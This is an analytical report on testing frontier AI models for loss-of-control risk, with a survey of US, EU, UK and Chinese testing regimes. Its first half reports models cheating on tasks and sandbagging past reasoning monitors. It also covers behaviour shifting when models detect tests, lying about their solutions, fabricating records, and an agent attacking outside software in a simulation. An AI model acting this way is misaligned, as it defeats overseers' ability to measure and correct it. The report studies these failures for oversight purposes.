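Differences in ability may explain part of the disagreement. The Next Web's figures count completed attacks, so a less capable model would score lower even if it tried just as often. The temptations also differ. In addition, Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

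Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, as saying that a fall from a high rate to about zero on specific tests looks like "whack-a-mole", in which developers remove particular behaviours but leave the underlying drives in place. OpenAI replies that it built no training exercises to match the honeypot, but penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks and used the honeypot to test whether that training carried over. The honeypot result is some evidence that it did, but AISI's simulation shows that it did not carry over to every similar situation.

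### Combining the signs into one score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine such results into one prediction. Their framework has three factors: misaligned motive, capability to do harm, and ability to evade monitoring. They divide these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, autonomy and deception, and measure them with 29 tasks. They multiply the three factor scores because they think control is at risk only when all three factors are present.

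Multiplication can give very different models the same score. A model that scores 0.4 on all three factors gets 0.064 overall, and so does a model that scores 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion. The second model's total is low only because it is weak at evasion, and doubling its evasion score would double the total.

To test the score, Huang and colleagues tried 13 models on 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model achieved a harmful objective without the monitor detecting it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was high, at 0.84, but with only 13 models the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 belong to the same Qwen family. The score is better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios will lead to failures. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the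 correlation fell to 0.57, which means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

The validation also used simulations that the researchers built from the same 13 aspects. Some instructions steered the model towards the harmful objective, so a high failure rate may partly measure obedience. The monitor was GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the models companies now use for monitoring. Predicting events like those of July would be a harder test, and none of the models involved in those events were among the 13 models in the validation.

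METR uses a similar division, but its third element describes the company rather than the model. Huang and colleagues measure how well a model evades one fixed monitor, whereas METR assesses what a particular company's permissions and monitors would let a model do. The same model could therefore pose a much larger risk at one company than at another, which a score for the model alone cannot capture.

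### Where loss of control begins

Huang and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which regaining control is very difficult or impossible. None of the July incidents meets that definition, because OpenAI and AISI both stopped their agents. Nobody can safely test for loss of control directly, so every test measures earlier signs. The dispute is over whether those signs predict loss of control.

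Cotra holds that no settled method exists, and METR is reluctant to rely on propensity benchmarks, which fits that view. The companies' policies reflect the same uncertainty. OpenAI sets no threshold for loss of control, and Google DeepMind sets only a lower-tier one. By contrast, AISI treats self-replication as a precursor worth tracking, and Huang and colleagues claim that their component scores already have predictive value.

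Component tests give usable warning, but mainly about the component they measure. In July, agents caused serious trouble without having to copy their weights or earn money to survive. The attack on Hugging Face could have happened even if a company had shown that its model could not replicate. METR's observations of agents cheating on hard tasks gave better warning, but no company had based a threshold on them.

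METR distinguishes starting a rogue deployment from hiding it and keeping it running, which could be the basis for a more practical threshold. A company could measure the last two by secretly setting up a harmless deployment and timing how long its security staff take to find it and shut it down. For comparison, in the July incidents, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its agents, while AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing and about another hour to stop them.

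## Whether a result can be trusted when the model may know it is being tested

A test for any of the three dangers can mislead even when its designers have chosen the right task. The table lists four common faults.

| Fault | What happens | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | The tester fails to bring out the model's full ability | Ability looks too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Ability looks too low |
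| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test and acts on that | Behaviour can look better or worse than in real use |
| Cheating | The model gets the score without doing the task | Ability looks too high if the tester counts it as a success, and may look too low if the tester counts it as a failure |

A test that underestimates a model's abilities makes the model look safer than it is. This matters for loss of control as well as for weapons and AI research, because developers often argue that a model could not escape or hide even if it tried.

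### When the tester gets too little out of the model

Tools let a model run calculations and check its work. More computing time lets it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Further training can teach it the answer format a test requires or stop it from refusing.

The result depended on computing time when OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked against a version that lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

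Refusals can have an equally large effect. On OpenAI's 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for experts. But it refused or avoided 16 of the questions. OpenAI also reports a score of 90 per cent, which counts all 16 as correct. If Astra had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored 86 per cent, above the experts rather than below them.

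Removing refusals doesn't always change the conclusion. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, the released model scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45, both far below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.75. OpenAI treats all such results as lower bounds, because longer runs, different prompts or further training might bring out more capability.

### Deliberate underperformance

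Experiments show that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second model then checked their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, it caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

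OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord. Telling Astra about the monitor did not alone make it hide its sandbagging on the weapons questions.

Testers can check for hidden abilities without reading a model's reasoning by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a narrow task. They train it on correct answers to a few dozen questions and then test it on others. A model that lacks the knowledge should improve slowly, because so few answers cannot teach it a whole field. If a model's score jumps from 40 to 75 per cent, it probably already had the ability. The jump doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because it may only have learned the answer format, but the higher score is the better estimate of its ability either way.

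The absence of a jump is weaker evidence. If the tester trains the model by rewarding its successes, one that never really tries will produce few successes to reward. Training it on correct answers avoids this problem, but someone has to know those answers.

Testers can also compare a score with what they would expect from the model's other results or from its predecessor. Astra scored zero on a protein-binding test on which Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. A helpful-only version of Astra also scored zero, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. A drop like this is a reason to read the transcripts. In this case, OpenAI's analysis found a different flaw, a variable name in the test environment that revealed how many answers were correct. Some earlier versions of the model had noticed it, and OpenAI retired the test.

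Comparing scores works best for detecting sandbagging when a model holds back on one subject and does its best on related ones. If it held back equally on all of them, or if its predecessor had held back too, the tester would expect too low a score and notice nothing unusual.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. A year later, Apollo found such mentions in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 27.7 per cent of runs at the high setting.

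These rates depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of them. Rates for different models are therefore comparable only on the same test, and even then they omit cases where a model recognises the test without saying so in its reasoning.

Anthropic tries to get round this with interpretability tools, which translate parts of a model's internal activity into something people can read. An investigator uses these tools, and a judge then rates from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

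A score of 6 means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a real choice, but they do not show whether that choice was better or worse than the one it would otherwise have made. cheema therefore criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without such an estimate, it is hard to see how a reader could correct Anthropic's safety findings.

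Evaluators can measure the effect by changing whether the model believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if it holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious benchmark would have underestimated its cheating about fivefold.

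Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Which way awareness pushes the result

Most people worry that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, it also threatens weapons tests, where a model might recognise a dangerous question and hold back.

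Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in an OpenAI test and in similar real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

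The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they knew they were being tested. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Presumably they mistook the warnings for part of the attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. Still, their result means that evaluators cannot correct for awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it appears in tests.

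A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models declared that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. So even if Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation because it thought they were fake, it might also mistake real targets for fake ones and attack them.

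### Why realistic tests help only in part

Evaluators can make a test look like ordinary work, but this becomes less effective as models improve. Stronger models detect inconsistent replies from tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a setting one generation of models treats as real may look artificial to the next.

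Even OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks contained clues that it was a test, because another model had to simulate the tools. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, quite close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable, but Astra may be better than Sol at spotting the differences.

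Some signs of a test are also hard to remove because they follow from the test's purpose. A loss-of-control test has to give the model a chance to do something forbidden, and such chances are rarer in normal work. The test also has to prevent real harm, so the forbidden option can't be entirely real.

Realism still has value, since a model that doesn't suspect a test can't adjust to it. But testers could also aim for evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. They can check this by running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did. Invariance would be more durable than realism because it would still hold if models got better at detecting tests. However, the check can miss a difference in behavior if the model suspects a test in both versions.

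### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating can make a measurement of ability almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

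| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have found a quicker way. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

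METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The cheating rate may also depend on the wording of the instructions, so another tester could get different figures from the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but that ranking holds only if one accepts the standard method.

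METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Sol hadn't cheated much on those benchmarks and that progress had not suddenly sped up.

Cheating has since become rarer in some models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from 25 scenarios run by Gray Swan, an AI testing company. The cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

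A low rate of detected cheating could mean that a model has stopped cheating, that it behaves better in tests, or that it hides its cheating better. peralice's automatic graders found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments. Some of the cases they did flag looked at first like grading errors, but the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to use numbers that differed from those in its code. METR said that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which suggested that OpenAI could catch worse misbehaviour, and that it might be more worried by a successor that seemed to misbehave much less.

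### How far written reasoning is still dependable

Reading a model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can reveal that the model suspects a test, has chosen to answer wrongly or is planning to cheat. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper whose authors included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

When METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report, the best models still had to reason in writing on hard tasks. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Monitoring is more likely to work without such training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write what the developer wants to see.

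Astra weakened the case for relying on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI accepts that models of this class could evade monitors that read only the reasoning, but stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them.

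Two measurements explain the change. In the first, AISI gave models competition mathematics problems to solve without writing any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The second measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. When instructions restricted that reasoning, such as by limiting which words a model could use, Astra complied in 61 per cent of cases of moderate length, Sol in 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 2 per cent. When told to think about something other than a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

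Astra sometimes reveals less of its reasoning even without an instruction to hide it. When OpenAI told it to attack a planted service and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained none.

Written reasoning still has some use, however. OpenAI gave Astra hard mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time. Such a monitor also caught every attack on the planted service. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. Written reasoning is least reliable for detecting misbehaviour that takes little thought and looks innocent, such as sandbagging on a multiple-choice test.

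Future designs could make reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before writing the next word. Outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It expects that if the decline continued in future models, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

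### Whether a reassuring result still means anything

Some researchers think these problems are close to making reassuring results worthless. OpenAI's Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Redwood Research argues that if models often notice an audit and can hide their aims, auditors should not expect to catch even a model that consistently pursues the wrong goals.

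The more often dangerous models notice a behaviour test and hide, the less a pass shows that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models pass the test 95 per cent of the time, and dangerous models that don't notice the test pass 20 per cent of the time. If no dangerous model notices, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 2 per cent. If dangerous models notice the test and hide successfully half the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 7 per cent. If they do so nine times in ten, it stays at almost 10 per cent.

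The result therefore loses value gradually, and Redwood Research suggests deciding how much to trust an audit by measuring how well models can evade it. Apollo concluded little from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, partly because the model often suspected it was being tested.

Others think that combining evidence keeps results useful. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. METR's Frontier Risk Report combined enough kinds of evidence that its conclusion did not depend on any single test. OpenAI uses auditing agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, so models' awareness of tests has not hidden all misbehaviour.

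Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three methods misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the model's written reasoning and the model leaves its plans out of that reasoning, all three could miss it 20 per cent of the time. Adding readings of the model's internal activity and records of real use is therefore more valuable than adding another scenario test marked by the same monitor.

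Explicit margins work well for errors with a known maximum. On a test about fixing published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41 per cent, and 45 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Both scores are below the experts' 54 per cent, so refusals cannot explain why it fell short. But a margin gives little protection against sandbagging, because a model can deliberately get any number of questions wrong.

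The sceptics are therefore most convincing about loss-of-control tests in which a model that is highly aware of being tested behaves well. A finding that a model lacks an ability can be stronger, provided that testers have given the model good tools and enough time, removed its refusals and tried further training. METR considered current models' limited ability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than their good behaviour, so its reassurance about Sol did not depend mainly on Sol behaving well. That argument will weaken as models become more capable.

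## How laws, agreements and company policies divide the work

Any arrangement for testing a frontier model has to settle who sets the threshold, who designs the test, who runs it, and who has the authority to act on the result. A developer working only under its own policy fills all four roles. Governments have taken over some of them, but which ones varies by place. The table shows how the roles are divided as of December 2026.

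| Regime | Sets the threshold | Designs the test | Runs the test | May act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy alone | Developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | Developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 (cyber only) | Director of the National Security Agency | Federal security agencies, in secret | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | Developer; the order creates no licensing power |
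| US testing agreements | No published threshold | The Commerce Department's centre | The centre, with other agencies | Developer |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer; an outside auditor checks its controls | Developer, overseen by a committee of its board |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress, in general terms | Developers and licensed verifiers | Developers and licensed verifiers | Developer; the government in an emergency |
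| California and New York | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can penalise breaches of the law |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Developer; the state enforces the law's duties |
| European Union | Developer, under a general legal duty | Developer; the Commission can design its own | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own | Developer; the Commission can fine it or order a recall |
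| United Kingdom | Developer | AISI, for its own tests | AISI, by agreement | Developer |
| China (forbidden content) | State standards committee | The committee sets the rules, and the provider writes the questions | Provider | Regulator |

### The federal test for cyber-attack

In early May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of AI models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

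The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

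The benchmarks and the threshold concern only cyber capability, so they would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also sets no threshold for AI research or loss of control. The Department of Commerce, whose testing centre has worked on biological and chemical risks, is only one of the bodies the security agencies must consult.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an engineer writing for the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The engineer proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for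 money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

This would take extra time and money, but it would also work for nuclear weapons, one of the dangers the order leaves out. The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons are federally funded research centres too, so the government could use the same kind of arrangement to test a model's nuclear knowledge without publishing the questions.

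### Testing by agreement

For biological and chemical weapons, the federal government relies on agreements with the companies. CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreements let the centre test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings, which serious nuclear tests would need. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's subjects, but not AI research or loss of control.

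The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Trump had ordered the executive branch on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre still had no permanent basis in law when it signed the May agreements.

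These agreements contain no published threshold, and CAISI says they produce shared information and "voluntary product improvements". A developer that disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway. The government has stronger powers, such as the export controls it used on Anthropic's models this year, but no rule ties their use to a test result.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

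The executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is a single page, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
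- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor

The Accord covers part of the loss-of-control problem, since the first layer is meant to stop models from breaking into other systems. Self-improvement does not appear in the summary. The auditor examines the company's controls but not what the model can do.

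The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. These meetings could eventually produce shared tests, but they carry a legal risk because plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord is voluntary, and its only statement on legislation is that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

In mid-October, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had set out "a protocol and path" for putting the Accord into effect, RedState reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In early November, the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

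Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the count starts from the announcement or the first meeting. At that meeting, the Force asked the president's science council to study the security of computer systems and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be either peaceful or harmful, and how to control models and ensure accountability. The council's work on controlling models is the closest any federal body has come to an official study of loss of control.

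The report is also due to cover standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their systems' safeguards. Such a requirement would give officials evidence from real use, which is now mostly shared only if developers choose to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

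### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would mainly require companies training the most capable models to disclose information about them, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents to the government. Independent verification organisations would review the companies' work.

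The bill sets one public standard for developers and verifiers, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", but does not prescribe a testing method. The government would license competing verifiers, who could each improve their methods, and could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that campaigns for this model, argues that a law with a fixed test would fall behind the science. But it also wants the bill strengthened so that the government could push a company to close a gap early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

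Revoking licences may not be enough to keep verifiers honest. For most products, bad inspection leads to a steady stream of failures, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years because nothing had gone wrong. The government would need another way to judge verifiers' work, such as giving several of them the same model and comparing their findings.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas Trahan's office had said the original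 package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law.

If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That month, Democrats will take control of the House committee that holds the bill, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to become its chairman. Democratic control may help Trahan's version in the House, but a federal law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

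### The state laws

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess whether a model has reached them, and use outside evaluators. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

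The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons and a model evading its developer's control. It does not include faster AI research, although the state could get some evidence about that from the required assessments of internal use.

SB 53 does not prescribe a test. A developer faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish what the law requires, makes false statements, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule allows changes like the one Anthropic made in August to its threshold for novel weapons.

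*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose their reasons, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

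Legislators have already heard some of that evidence. Scott Wisor, policy director of the non-profit Secure AI, testified to a committee in Illinois that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. He could cite the published results of the companies' own evaluations instead of asking the committee to take the danger on trust.

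New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, but the state does not choose their tests.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring audits. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes the three as otherwise functionally the same. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in May, and it has since become law. A developer must explain how it applies industry standards, measures its models' capabilities and estimates the chance of catastrophe. From 2028, it must also hire a third-party auditor to check its compliance.

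A coalition of startups called the audits an expensive burden on companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold largely resolves that problem, since a company that size can afford an auditor. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, instead called many of the requirements modest for technology on this scale and wanted lawmakers to build on them.

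A company can pass a compliance audit even if its test underestimates what a model can do. Suppose a framework requires a company to ask each new model 100 questions about laboratory work, and treats a score below 70 as evidence that the model could not help a novice. The company tests the public version, which refuses 40 questions and answers 55 of the other 60 correctly. The auditor confirms that the company asked the questions, recorded a score of 55 and followed its rule. The company passes the audit, although the model correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions it attempted.

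California's newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could keep unqualified or compromised firms out of the market. The process does not settle what auditors should accept as a sound test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

### The European Union's duty to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This threshold determines which models the duty covers, but does not measure how dangerous they are.

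The Act does not contain the protocols, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign it must show compliance in some other way. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber-attack and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, loss of control includes self-replication, self-improvement and models that create or improve other AI systems without human involvement. The Code therefore covers all three dangers, but it treats self-improvement as a source of loss of control and sets no measure of how fast research is moving.

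Signatories still define their own risk tiers and choose their tests, but the Code sets conditions on how they test. Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and must bring out as much of a model's ability as a likely misuser could. Developers must also guard against sandbagging. A company that tested only the public version of its model, as in the invented audit above, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

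The Code also requires outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter because qualified evaluators are scarce. If outside testing were an absolute condition of release, developers who couldn't find an evaluator would be unable to release their models in Europe.

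The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also gets expertise through contracts with METR and other outside organisations.

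These powers make the Commission the only public body in the table that can both test models itself for weapons or loss-of-control capabilities and compel a developer to act on the result. Their main limit is that the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A model that an American company used only for its own research might fall outside them, even if it greatly sped up that research. California's duty to report on internal use suits that case better, although California cannot order the company to stop.

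### Britain and China

AISI has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. It relies on agreements with developers, but it designs and runs its own tests, including the self-replication benchmark and the simulation in which Astra attacked outside software. A developer may publish the results, change the model or release it regardless. Developers have some reason to cooperate, because AISI's tests can find faults that their own staff missed, and because others would notice a refusal.

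In October 2026 AISI published the post "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". Such guidance is not legally binding in Britain, but it could have more effect in the United States, where the Illinois law requires developers to explain how they apply industry standards. If AISI's recommendations become the accepted standard, an American company may have to explain to a state why it has not followed them.

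China has compulsory tests, but mostly for purposes other than finding dangerous capabilities. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical rules for the tests in February 2024. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, many of which are political, and a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in that second set, and no more than 5 per cent of another set that it should answer.

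Of the regimes in the table, only these rules have a published pass mark. But they measure refusals, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass by declining to share it. Refusals are weak protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, as with many leading Chinese models, because a user may be able to remove them.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same committee published in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility of AI escaping human control as dangers. The framework is guidance and sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop.

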